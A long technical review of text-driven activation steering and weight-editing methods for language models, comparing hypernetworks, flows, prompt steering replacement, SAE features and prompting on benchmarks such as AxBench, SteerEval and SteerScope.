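Training leaves Gemma's weights frozen and adjusts the hypernetwork so that the steered Gemma gives a higher probability to example replies that answer the question and follow the request. The loss depends only on the text, so nobody has to know the right vector in advance. The 16,000 training requests come from AxBench, which took them from descriptions of SAE features, and each comes with 72 different prompts.

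For testing, GPT-4o-mini gives each reply 0, 1 or 2 for showing the requested concept (C), following the user's instruction (I) and fluency (F). The final score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero for any of the three makes the score zero. In the table, "seen" means the request was in the training set, though the test prompts were new.

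| Method | 2B, held-out | 2B, seen | 9B, held-out | 9B, seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.762 | 0.731 | 1.091 | 1.075 |
| HyperSteer | 0.608 | 0.742 | 0.934 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer, request only | 0.373 | 0.512 | 0.633 | 0.751 |
| ReFT-r1, trained for each behaviour | – | 0.509 | – | 0.630 |

HyperSteer matches prompting on the behaviours it was trained on, but on held-out behaviours it scores 20% lower with the smaller model and 14% lower with the larger one. Even so, its vectors for held-out behaviours outscored those that ReFT-r1 had learned from examples of each behaviour. This is good evidence that one network can replace thousands of separate training runs.

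The third row shows the effect of letting the hypernetwork read the model's activations, which raised the score on held-out behaviours from 0.373 to 0.608 with the 2B model. Without the activations, the hypernetwork produces the same vector for a given steering request, whatever the user's prompt.

### Replacing the vector with a flow

HyperSteer still adds one vector to every token in a single step. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, move each token's activation in several small steps and let its direction change along the way. Their method, FLAS, trains a velocity field, a network that takes an activation h, a time t and a written description c and gives the direction and speed of movement. The program applies it N times:

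new h = h + (T/N) · v(h, t, c)

The flow time T sets the steering strength. If v gave the same vector everywhere, this would be ordinary steering at strength T.

An activation might start at (0.5, 1, −1), with T = 2 and N = 2, so each step has size 1. If the field first gives (0, 1, 0), the activation moves to (0.5, 2, −1). If the field there gives (2, 0, 0), the activation then moves to (2.5, 2, −1). With T = 1, the first step would end at (0.5, 1.5, −1), where the field might point in a different direction, so halving T needn't halve the total movement. Jin and colleagues vary T randomly between 0.5 and 2 during training so that the field works over a range of strengths.

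The network receives the description through cross-attention and also uses attention between tokens, so different tokens can move in different directions. It is trained with the usual loss on example replies, plus a penalty when different concepts produce similar velocities. This penalty stops the network from learning to apply the same change regardless of the description.

With T = 2 and three steps for every concept, FLAS scored 1.015 on held-out concepts with the 2B Gemma and 1.113 with the 9B. Jin and colleagues describe it as the first learned steering method to beat prompting consistently on AxBench. The 2B result supports this, since prompting scored 0.762, but on the 9B model FLAS led by only 0.022. AxBench's creators did not publish their held-out concepts, so Jin and colleagues chose 100 of their own and took the prompting scores from earlier work. The choice of concepts could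 easily account for the small lead on the 9B model.

On the 2B model, FLAS scored 0.837 with a single step and 0.970 with two. Even the single-step score exceeds HyperSteer's 0.608, so much of the improvement over HyperSteer doesn't depend on following a curved path. In a ten-step version at the higher strengths, early and late steps pointed in quite different directions, with an average cosine similarity below 0.25 (1 would mean the same direction). The total movements of different tokens had an average similarity of 0.29, whereas adding the same vector to every token would give exactly 1.

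Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UniSteer*, use a flow in a way that comes from image editing, where a program partly turns a picture back into noise and then rebuilds it to fit a new caption. They first train a network to turn noise into realistic activations. For random noise a₀ and a real activation a₁, the training program picks a point between them:

aₜ = (1 − t) · a₀ + t · a₁

The network receives this point, the time t and a description such as "Be helpful", and learns to predict the velocity a₁ − a₀. Following its predictions turns noise into an activation that fits the description, and the process can be reversed to turn an activation into noise.

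To steer, UniSteer runs a real activation part of the way back under a description of the current behaviour, then forwards under a description of the target behaviour:

edited activation = forward from 1 − λ to 1 under target( backward from 1 to 1 − λ under source( activation ) )

The strength λ ranges from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which takes the activation all the way back to noise. If the two descriptions are the same, moving the activation toward noise and back should roughly restore it, so the change comes mainly from the difference between the descriptions.

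Shi and colleagues trained one such network for each of three small models, using activations from about 270,000 examples. Each cell in the table gives the scores of the unsteered model, the best competing steering method and UniSteer, in that order.

| Test | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona traits, out of 100 | 19 / 67 / 72 | 4 / 55 / 78 | 5 / 81 / 82 |
| Truthful and informative answers | 64 / 73 / 68 | 54 / 74 / 71 | 86 / 88 / 91 |
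| AxBench, out of 2 | 0 / 0.42 / 0.36 | 0 / 0.56 / 0.74 | 0 / 0.60 / 0.68 |
| Constraints met, ten at once | 5.6% / 5.8% / 6.8% | 5.0% / 5.2% / 6.6% | 10.4% / 11.5% / 13.1% |

UniSteer did best in nine of the twelve comparisons, although most of its competitors had a separate direction or module for each behaviour. The persona scores are inflated for all the methods, because Shi and colleagues averaged only replies that scored above 40 for coherence. The persona, truthfulness and AxBench comparisons have no prompting baseline. In the test with ten constraints, steering was added to the benchmark's own prompts and improved scores by at most 2.6 percentage points. UniSteer can take a combination of requirements in a single sentence, but the model still fails to meet most of them.

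### Copying what a prompt does

Prompting also turns a written request into an internal change, and researchers can measure that change. *Steer Like the LLM* takes a reply that a model wrote under an instruction and runs it through the model twice, once with the instruction in the prompt and once without. The text of the reply is the same in both runs, so any difference in its activations comes from the instruction:

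effect at token i = activation with instruction − activation without

Adding a fixed vector could reproduce an instruction's effect on activations only if that effect had the same direction and size at every token. In Llama-3.2-3B, an instruction to be sycophantic changed activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. The same pattern appeared with other behaviours and models.

Steering with the same strength at every token copies an instruction poorly when the instruction's effect varies between tokens. Suppose an instruction pushes four successive tokens by 4, 0, 0 and 0 along one direction. The constant push that minimises the squared error is the average of these values, 1. It misses by 3 on the first token and by 1 on each of the others, for a total squared error of 12. With no push, the error is 16, so the best constant removes only a quarter of it and also shifts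 three tokens that the instruction did not. A constant push of 4 would match the first token but raise the total error to 48.

Prompt steering replacement (PSR) learns where to push as well as in which direction:

steered activation = activation + α · r(activation · w + b) · z

Here z is the direction, and r again turns negative numbers into zero. The vector w and the number b determine how strongly to steer each token, based on its current activation. Apart from r and b, the formula has the same form as a LoRA of rank one. One version of PSR applies it at a single layer, and another applies it at every layer.

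To get training data, the developer writes pairs of prompts that differ only in the target behaviour. The model replies to the prompts that request the behaviour, and automatic judges can discard replies that are incoherent or don't show it. Training then adjusts w, b and z to bring the steered activations closer to those that the instruction produces. Because filtering removes failed replies from the data, PSR can in principle do better than the prompt it copies. On three benchmarks, PSR outperformed existing activation steering methods, especially among highly coherent replies. It also compared well with prompting on AxBench and on persona traits.

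PSR accepts ordinary language only while the developer is building it. PSR saves the developer from collecting examples by hand, but each new behaviour needs its own w, b and z, and therefore its own training run.

### Choosing features from a query

Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses an existing SAE instead of a hypernetwork. Given a request such as "be funny", it generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds the SAE features that distinguish them and optimises their values. It returns a short list of features with a value to set for each. Training the SAE takes the most compute, but this is done before Auto Steer is used.

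*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) compared Auto Steer with adding the request to the prompt. For each of 14 requested styles, two Llama models answered 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and explained their reasoning. GPT-4o-mini then rated behaviour and coherence on five-point scales.

| Method | Behaviour, 8B | Coherence, 8B | Correct answers, 8B | Behaviour, 70B | Coherence, 70B | Correct answers, 70B |
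|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% | 3.09 | 4.94 | 85.5% |
| Prompting | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% | 3.11 | 4.94 | 86.9% |
| Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| Both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer produced more of the requested behaviour on both models, but greatly reduced accuracy. When it made the 8B model "educational and accessible", only 24.7% of answers were correct, about what guessing among four options would give. Some of the lost accuracy comes from replies that gave no answer in the required format. Sprejer and colleagues counted these replies, which were often incoherent, as wrong.

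The behaviour scores for prompting are strangely low. On the 70B model, asking for a style raised the average by just 0.02 points. This is partly because answers to academic questions already sound professional and analytical, which leaves little room to improve on those styles. But the unprompted replies scored only about 1 for humour and empathy, which left room to improve, so the prompts were probably weak. A better prompt might have matched Auto Steer's behaviour scores without the damage.

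### Running an interpretability tool in reverse

Some tools that translate activations into words can also work in reverse. In *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, Makwana (2026) inverted the Jacobian lens, which interprets an activation as the words it makes the model likely to produce. This turned a few words related to a concept into a steering vector, with no further training. In a small Qwen model, the method worked well for simple behaviours such as writing in capitals but was unreliable for complex behaviours that a few words can't express.

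Anthropic's natural language autoencoders can handle longer descriptions. Each consists of two language models trained together. One, the verbaliser, describes an activation in text, and the other, the reconstructor, estimates the activation from that description alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built them mainly to inspect models, but also used them to steer Claude Opus 4.6.

In one experiment, Opus had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". At the line break, the verbaliser's description suggested that the model was planning to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other to get a vector d, which they added at the line break:

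steered activation = h + α · ‖h‖ · d / ‖d‖

Dividing by the length of d and multiplying by the length of h makes α the length of the push relative to that of the activation. With an α of 0.5, the push is half as long as the activation for every edit. This avoids one problem with ordinary steering strengths, which depend on the length of each vector.

When the steering was strong enough, Opus stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended with "mouse" or "house". The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". In a separate toy experiment, the researchers used the same technique to change which replies Opus predicted would earn a reward. They weren't trying to outperform other steering methods. The technique is still far from a general control system, because a developer has to edit a description of what the model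 represents at one token, whereas a request such as "be warmer" concerns the whole reply.

### From text to weights

A hypernetwork can also produce weight changes. *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) did this with adapters, small extra modules placed inside each layer. The paper first trained the main network to handle many tasks, then trained a hypernetwork to specialise it from a task description. *From Instance Training to Instruction Learning* (2024) generated LoRA matrices from a task's instructions and examples.

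Text-to-LoRA, which Charakorn and colleagues introduced in 2025, needs only a written description of the task. *PRISP* (2026), a paper on personalising models, summarises it as

(A₁, B₁), (A₂, B₂), …, (A_L, B_L) = H(t)

where t is the description, H is the hypernetwork and L is the number of layers it changes. The program applies these matrices as in ordinary LoRA, but computes no gradients for the new task.

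The hypernetwork has to generate many more numbers than HyperSteer does. A rank-8 LoRA for one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix contains 65,536 numbers, 16 times as many as a steering vector of the same width, and the hypernetwork has to generate a pair of matrices for every layer it changes. In return, the effect of the LoRA can vary with the input without running the hypernetwork again.

*vSFT* (2026) points out that developers can store and edit such adapters as text and generate the matrices only when they need them. Its own hypernetwork updates an agent's weights in response to a supervisor's written feedback. Other successors convert documents, code repositories and agents' skills into LoRAs. *MoEGen* (2026) describes another, HyperEdit, which adapts a model to individual text-editing requests. This is the closest match to the publisher's request to rewrite a story for younger readers. Most of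 this work aims to teach models a task or some knowledge, so it provides little evidence about adjusting a trait without changing anything else.

### GPT-6 Astra's weight edit

A general-purpose language model can also edit another model's weights in response to a written request, without a hypernetwork. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to improve Qwen3.5-0.8B's mathematics without using gradients. Astra changed 0.016% of Qwen's weights, and Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

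The small model failed mainly by looping. On 93% of the problems, it repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. The prompt to Astra mentioned looping as a possible cause but didn't suggest a remedy. According to Barry's reconstruction in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (2026), Astra computed its looping direction u as a difference of averages from just four pairs of short texts, each pair containing a productive and a looping version of the same reasoning.

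Astra then edited the output matrices of the multilayer perceptrons in two layers. Each column w of such a matrix is the vector that one neuron adds to the residual stream. Astra changed columns as follows:

new w = w − α · (u · w) · u

If a column pushes by 2 in the looping direction, α = 1 removes the push and α = 6 turns it into a push of 10 in the opposite direction. Editing every column at α = 1 raised accuracy on practice problems from about 9% to 33%, while using a random direction gave only 12.5%. Astra's final version used α = 6 on the 64 columns in each layer that contributed most to looping, and reached 55%.

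All these changes are multiples of u, so the edit amounts to activation steering. ZhiW also found that Astra's short synthetic texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's real output, but the advantage was modest in Barry's tests. When the same method chose the columns, Astra's direction scored 51.7% on MATH-500 and a direction from Qwen's own reasoning scored 47.8%.

That method was a linear program, a standard way to find the best solution under linear constraints. It matched Astra's result while changing an eighth as many weights. Each run took about a minute, whereas Astra had spent about eight hours choosing columns and strengths. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, got most of the benefit from two to nine minutes of fine-tuning. Syed's edit acted like a vector added to the residual stream. Combining a half-strength version of it with Astra's edit raised the score to 62.2%,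 compared with 52.1% for Astra's edit alone in the same test.

Astra's original gain on Qwen came from removing an obstacle to using an ability the model already had. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) cites a test in which the unedited model scored 44–52% with its long "thinking" mode off, as it is by default. On Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the mathematics score only from 6.8% to 7.7%.

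honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that readers would wrongly assume Astra worked out the repair just by looking at raw weights. In other experiments Astra did identify small networks that way, but for Qwen it wrote Python programs and ran the model. Takehi and colleagues published complete logs, as Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, notes with approval, so others could check this.

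Astra's result is impressive for behavioural control because the agent received a goal in ordinary language and did the work of a steering researcher. It made contrasting examples, extracted a direction, chose where to apply it and tested several strengths. Unlike a hypernetwork, an agent that can do this doesn't depend on a fixed list of training requests. It saves the developer labour, but Astra took about ten hours to settle on an edit for one goal, and a second goal would require another search.

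### Requests unlike those in training

The held-out scores for HyperSteer and FLAS show that both can handle concepts they weren't trained on. FLAS's score drops less on these concepts, by 0.010 on the 2B model (from 1.025 to 1.015) and 0.072 on the 9B (from 1.185 to 1.113), while HyperSteer's drops by 0.134 and 0.157.

However, these held-out concepts come from the same collection as the training concepts. All are descriptions of SAE features, and they tend to name something for the reply to include. A bank might instead ask a model to "sound warmer when a customer is upset, but don't promise a refund". A high AxBench score doesn't show that a hypernetwork can translate either the condition or the prohibition in that request. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their concepts are limited in scope and complexity. UniSteer's training data is more varied, but it includes examples from the same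 sources as its tests of persona traits and multiple constraints. Shi and colleagues also haven't tested UniSteer on long replies, long conversations or complex reasoning.

Larger collections of requests should help. HyperSteer's held-out score rises by roughly the same amount each time the number of training requests is multiplied by the same factor. If the pattern continues, repeating the gain made between 1,600 and 16,000 requests would take 160,000. FLAS overtook the prompting baseline between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts and was still improving at 16,000. But more requests of the same kind may not teach a network about conditions and prohibitions if hardly any of the requests contain them.

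A developer may not notice when a hypernetwork produces the wrong vector for a request. A chat model can reply to an unclear instruction with a clarifying question, but HyperSteer returns a vector for any text, even nonsense, without an explanation. The developer therefore has to test each new request on sample prompts, which offsets some of the convenience of writing it in ordinary language.

### Whether the text can set the degree

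In all of these methods, the text mainly determines what kind of behaviour the model shows. Most have a separate setting for strength: T in FLAS, λ in UniSteer, and α in PSR and the natural language autoencoders. HyperSteer has no such setting. A developer could multiply its vector by a number, but the network wasn't trained with vectors at different strengths.

A user can type "slightly formal" into HyperSteer or FLAS, but their training does little to distinguish it from "formal". The AxBench data pairs each concept with replies that show it but does not grade how strongly they show it. The test gives higher scores to replies that include more of the concept, so a network that ignored "slightly" could still score well.

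A separate number is more useful if it has a consistent meaning. T provides finer control than an adverb, but T = 1 for formality doesn't necessarily produce the same amount of behaviour as T = 1 for caution. PSR's α comes closer to a consistent meaning because, during training, it is the score that a judge gave the reply for the target behaviour. A reply that scores 0.4 trains the network at α = 0.4, so a developer who later sets α to 0.4 is requesting a level of behaviour that the training data defined, at least if that data includes replies with intermediate scores.

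A hypernetwork could also be trained on requests that contain numbers, such as "formality 0.3", paired with replies that a scorer had rated 0.3. MCTune used a similar method to teach a model what its numerical tags meant, training it on replies with measured properties. HyperSteer, FLAS and UniSteer don't do this, so a developer who wants replies to be "slightly warmer" has to supply "warmer" as text and find the right strength by trial.

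## How the methods compare when tested side by side

In most direct comparisons so far, a well-written prompt gives the best balance between control and side effects. The best trained steering methods can produce more of the target behaviour than prompting, but they also change the model's other behaviour more. The ranking depends heavily on the kind of behaviour being tested, and combining prompting with steering often works better than either one alone.

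### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering on two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights. It tested two layers in each model, with 500 concepts per layer taken from descriptions of SAE features. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 replies that included it as positive examples, and the Gemma model's own answers to other instructions served as 72 negative examples. Each method was then used to work the concept into answers to ten ordinary instructions. For methods with an adjustable strength, five of these instructions were used to choose the strength and the other five to calculate the score.

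The score is the same harmonic mean of concept, relevance and fluency marks as in HyperSteer's test. A reply with marks of 2, 1 and 1 scores

3 / (1/2 + 1/1 + 1/1) = 1.2

A reply with marks of 2, 2 and 0 has an ordinary average of 1.33, but its harmonic mean counts as 0. A method therefore can't make up for ignoring the question by mentioning the concept more often.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
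|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to activations at several layers) | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning, 20 concepts only | 0.68 | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained vector) | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 |

Prompting and LoReFT tied on the smaller Gemma model. Prompting scored highest overall because its score rose by half on the larger model, while the other methods' scores barely changed. The larger model follows instructions better, and only prompting depends directly on that ability.

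A method could detect a concept well and still be poor at producing it. Wu and colleagues also measured how well each method could tell whether a text contained a concept, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A linear probe, which learns a direction that separates examples with the concept from examples without it, scored 0.940 for detection but only 0.098 for steering.

The negative examples may have put difference of means at a disadvantage. They came from a different model than the positive examples and were responses to different instructions, so the vector could also reflect differences in subject and writing style.

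### What an AxBench score means

Even the best score in the table is little more than half the maximum, and a high score doesn't always mean good control. In one of Jørgensen and Hansen's examples, a user asks how to say "good evening" in French while a program steers the model towards alcohol. The model answers "Bonsoir" and then warns the user about excessive drinking. The judge gave this answer 2 for the concept, 2 for relevance and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.5. AxBench rewards methods for inserting a subject where it doesn't belong, which few developers want. For example, a bank might want its assistant to sound warmer without mentioning warmth.

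The choice of concepts adds to this problem. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that automatic descriptions of SAE features tend to be about individual words and miss more abstract ideas. A method could do well on these concepts and badly on traits, or the reverse.

The judge also makes mistakes. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered a model towards "training" and asked it to draw a house in text characters, it built the house from the word "hypertrophy", which means muscle growth. The judge gave the drawing 0 for the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen also ran a small trial with Danish students, who rated some aspects more generously than GPT-4o-mini did, but they found no clear evidence that the judge favoured particular methods.

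In AxBench's own check of its judge, five people each scored 30 steered replies. According to Yang and colleagues, the people's scores correlated at 0.57 with one another and 0.58 with the judge's. The judge's agreement with people is therefore moderate, and about as good as their agreement with one another. Averaging over thousands of replies reduces random disagreement but not any consistent bias, which would also affect the several later tests of steering that use the same judge.

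### A better result for sparse autoencoders

AxBench's low score for SAE features could mean that the features steer badly or that their descriptions are wrong. If a feature described as "sport" makes a model write about medals, it will fail a test for sport however well it controls the output.

Jørgensen and Hansen tested this explanation by relabelling the features. They ran Gemma-2-9B on posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to physics, and recorded which features were active on each post. They then matched features to the tags users had given the posts. A feature that was often active on posts tagged "baseball" but rarely on others became a candidate for that label. After dropping rare tags, and features that had little effect on the output, they kept the 50 best matches.

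On several of the forums, the relabelled features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting still did better, and its scores also rose, probably because "baseball" is easier to understand than many of the original descriptions. Clearer wording can't fully explain the features' improvement, though, because the gap between SAE steering and prompting on the concept score alone mostly closed. This suggests that the new labels also describe what the features do more accurately.

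The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench and didn't train LoRA on the new labels. Prompting did better on those labels, so LoRA might have too. Their method also starts from features that match a label well, whereas a developer starts with a target behaviour and may find that no feature matches it. The same method did not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with a different set of SAEs.

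Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend SAE steering for deployed products. They describe it as "controlled damage" to the model and think it is mainly useful in research, where researchers can use it to test whether a feature's label is right.

### From broad traits to exact words

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* introduced the SteerEval benchmark, which tests the same kind of behaviour at three levels of specificity. At the first level, the model is told what to express, such as enthusiasm. At the second, it is told how to express it, for example through celebratory emphasis. At the third, it must use exact wording, such as the word "hooray". SteerEval has eight targets at each level in each of three areas: personality, sentiment and features of language. GPT-4.1-mini scores each response from 0 to 4 on concept, relevance and fluency, and the overall score is again the harmonic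 mean of the three.

The table gives the overall scores on Gemma-2-9B, averaged over the three areas.

| Method | Broad intent | Manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompting | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Prompting with three examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 |
| Difference of means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| RePS (a vector trained on preferences) | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

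Steering and prompting work equally well at the broadest level. At the finest level, prompting still works as well, but difference-of-means steering does no better than leaving the model alone. Stronger steering often didn't help with exact wording, even when it was strong enough to damage the rest of the reply.

This pattern makes sense for a method that adds the same vector at every token. Enthusiasm can affect a whole reply, but "hooray" should appear only once or twice. With the word given in a prompt, the model can put it where it fits.

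The tie at the broadest level depends partly on the model and the prompt. On Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, RePS scored 2.79 and 2.87 for broad intent, slightly better than a plain prompt but worse than a prompt with three examples, which scored 3.08 and 3.33. Giving the prompt three examples seems fair, since the steering methods had 70 training examples per target. Adding more examples, up to 16, helped little for the targets tested at the first two levels and sometimes made exact wording worse.

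Difference of means did far better on SteerEval's broad traits than on AxBench's concepts, probably more because of the type of target than the training data. The training data may have helped somewhat, since SteerEval's positive and negative examples answer the same question and differ in as few words as possible. But difference of means still did poorly on AxBench's concepts when Yang and colleagues later used paired answers to the same instructions. SteerEval's first level is therefore a better guide than AxBench for the bank's request for a warmer assistant.

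SteerEval tests only one target at a time, in a single turn of conversation. It also doesn't vary the degree of the behaviour requested, so even its finest level doesn't test whether a method can make a reply slightly more enthusiastic.

### Counting more side effects

AxBench and SteerEval measure only two side effects, loss of relevance and fluency. A steered model could stay relevant and fluent but become worse at mathematics or more willing to help with a crime. Yang and colleagues built SteerScope to detect such changes. They ran 23 methods on the two Gemma-2 models, using AxBench's concepts and up to 14 strengths for each adjustable method.

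SteerScope has 15 metrics. One measures how clearly the reply expresses the concept, and 11 measure side effects:

- relevance and fluency
- general knowledge, language understanding and mathematics
- compliance with checkable instructions, such as a required format
- truthfulness and two measures of social bias
- compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones

The other three measure how well control carries over to other languages, how many training examples a method needs, and how much the result depends on which examples it gets.

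For each side-effect metric, Yang and colleagues compare the controlled model with the original and divide the change by the metric's range. They then take the average:

composite side effect = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₁) / 11

A composite of 0.10 means that the 11 metrics got worse by an average of ten percentage points of their range.

On both models, no activation steering method expressed the concept more clearly than prompting while keeping its composite side effect as small. A-PSR, the version of prompt steering replacement that acts at every layer, came closest. At its best overall setting, it raised the concept score by 1.20 points out of 2 on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

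The next table shows part of this trade-off for Gemma-2-2B, from a test with 50 concepts and English instructions. Each method was used at the strength that worked best for it overall. Each figure is the change in score (out of 2) from the uncontrolled model.

| Method | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 |
| Prompting, fixed sentence | 0.765 | 0.304 | 0.019 |
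| LoRA | 1.078 | 0.304 | 0.028 |
| A-PSR | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.068 |
| FLAS | 1.061 | 0.671 | 0.146 |
| HyperSteer | 0.793 | 0.343 | 0.156 |
| Difference of means | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.260 |

Prompting gained 7.7 marks for the concept for each mark it lost in relevance and fluency combined. LoRA gained 3.2, A-PSR 2.4 and difference of means 0.6. A developer who needs the concept to be as clear as possible might still choose A-PSR, which scores 0.355 higher than prompting on the concept but loses a further 0.427 in relevance and fluency.

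The wording of the prompt made a large difference. In the first row, another language model wrote a short prompt for each concept. The second row used the same sentence for every concept, telling the model to include the concept even if the answer didn't make sense. That prompt gained only 2.4 marks per mark lost, about the same as A-PSR, so the finding that prompting beats steering applies only to good prompts.

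The training data may have caused some of the relevance loss in the other methods. Yang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 write the positive examples, with instructions to include the concept even if the reply wasn't fully coherent. LoRA learned from those examples, so it may have learned to go off topic. The training data can't explain the whole gap, because the prompts also allowed the model to mention the concept out of context.

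### Whether the average is fair

The composite weights all 11 side effects equally, but some may matter more to a developer than others. Suppose a method took a model from complying with no harmful requests to complying with all of them, and changed nothing else. Its composite would be 1/11, or about 0.09, which is better than A-PSR's even though no bank would accept the resulting model.

Yang and colleagues tested whether other weightings would change the result for prompting. They drew a million random sets of weights and checked whether any other method had both a clearer concept and a smaller composite under each set. When all sets of weights were equally likely, prompting was unbeaten in 99.8% of draws on the smaller model and 99.9% on the larger. When the draws favoured weights concentrated on a few metrics, the figures fell to 89% and 92%.

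The main result therefore doesn't depend much on equal weighting. But "unbeaten" means only that no method both expresses the concept more clearly than prompting and has fewer side effects. A method such as A-PSR, which expresses the concept more clearly but has more side effects, can also be unbeaten. The rankings of methods also differed by side effect, so a developer who cares most about one ability would need to look at that metric separately.

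At low strength, several steering methods raised Gemma-2-2B's scores on the general knowledge test as a side effect. Reversing the steering direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss, so the gain came from the particular direction and not just from disturbing the model slightly.

### Other languages and fewer examples

A method that works in English may have more side effects in another language. Yang and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B the same instructions in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, without changing the method or its strength. On average across the other four languages, prompting kept all of the improvement in overall score that it had achieved in English, LoRA and A-PSR kept 92%, HyperSteer 57%, difference of means 46% and FLAS 43%.

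For most methods, the target behaviour carried over to other languages better than the quality of the reply did. HyperSteer's concept gain was 0.79 in English and 0.80 in the other languages, but its relevance loss rose from 0.34 to 0.72 and its fluency loss from 0.16 to 0.45. A developer who checked only whether the behaviour appeared would miss this decline. FLAS was an exception, as its concept gain fell from 1.06 to 0.47. Its ability to turn an unfamiliar description into a change of activations doesn't guarantee that it can handle the same description when the user's language changes.

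To measure how much data each method needs, Yang and colleagues reduced the training set from 144 examples per concept to as few as six. On the larger model, HyperSteer and difference of means kept a relatively large part of their full effect with a few examples, while A-PSR, FLAS, LoRA and ReFT-r1 needed more examples.

These percentages can make a weak method look better than it is, since keeping most of a small effect is easier than keeping most of a large one. HyperSteer also benefits from training one network on all 500 concepts together, which gives it 3,000 examples in total even at six per concept. A developer with six examples of a single behaviour wouldn't get the same result by training HyperSteer on them alone.

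### Tests that steering wins

Several steering methods now score higher than prompting on AxBench. *Steer Like the LLM* reports that A-PSR scored 0.871 on the 2B model, compared with 0.731 for prompting, and 1.120 on the 9B model, compared with 1.075 for prompting. A-PSR scored higher because its replies expressed the concept more clearly, but on the 2B model they were also noticeably less relevant. In SteerScope, A-PSR also expressed the concept more clearly and had larger side effects.

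A more convincing win comes from *Steer Like the LLM*, which compared personality traits at equal coherence. It adjusted the strength of each method until the replies were as coherent as prompted ones, then measured how strongly they showed malice, sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts. The scores are out of 100.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
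| A-PSR | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Difference of means | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |

A-PSR and prompting perform about equally well on the Llama models, but A-PSR is clearly better on Qwen. The test doesn't cover knowledge, safety or SteerScope's other side effects. All three traits are also undesirable, so models may comply less with prompts for them than with prompts for warmth.

*Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) raised and lowered each of the "big five" personality traits, which include extraversion and agreeableness, in 14 models. GPT-5.1 scored how the models responded to described situations. In 11 of the 14, adding vectors changed the traits 4% to 16% more than an established method of personality prompting did. The score adds up how far each trait moved in both directions, so it doesn't measure side effects. SteerEval also found steering strongest for broad traits,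 which makes this result more believable.

### Using a prompt and a vector together

Developers can combine prompting with steering. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* found that using both moved psychological traits further than either method alone in 13 of the 14 models. The gain over prompting was between 6% and 22%.

*Steer Like the LLM* found a similar benefit for formatting instructions, which a program can check. Each cell in this table gives the percentage of replies that followed the instruction, then coherence out of 100. S-PSR is the single-layer version of PSR.

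| Model | Prompting | S-PSR | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 72.5 / 84.6 | 62.8 / 89.1 | 89.8 / 82.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 66.8 / 88.6 | 54.9 / 89.5 | 83.2 / 84.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.8 / 81.5 | 62.7 / 87.6 | 85.5 / 75.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85.7 / 94.8 | 66.1 / 95.5 | 93.1 / 94.6 |

With the combination, every model followed far more instructions. Coherence fell by 6 points on Mistral-7B but barely fell on Gemma-2-9B, which followed instructions best of the four models.

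Prompting and steering probably complement each other because a prompt can state details that a vector can't, while the vector makes the model more likely to follow the instruction. For example, some instructions contain a number, such as "include two sections". Steering alone often fails on these because a single vector for "write in sections" doesn't specify how many. With such instructions excluded, S-PSR alone did better than prompting on two of the four models, and A-PSR alone did better on three.

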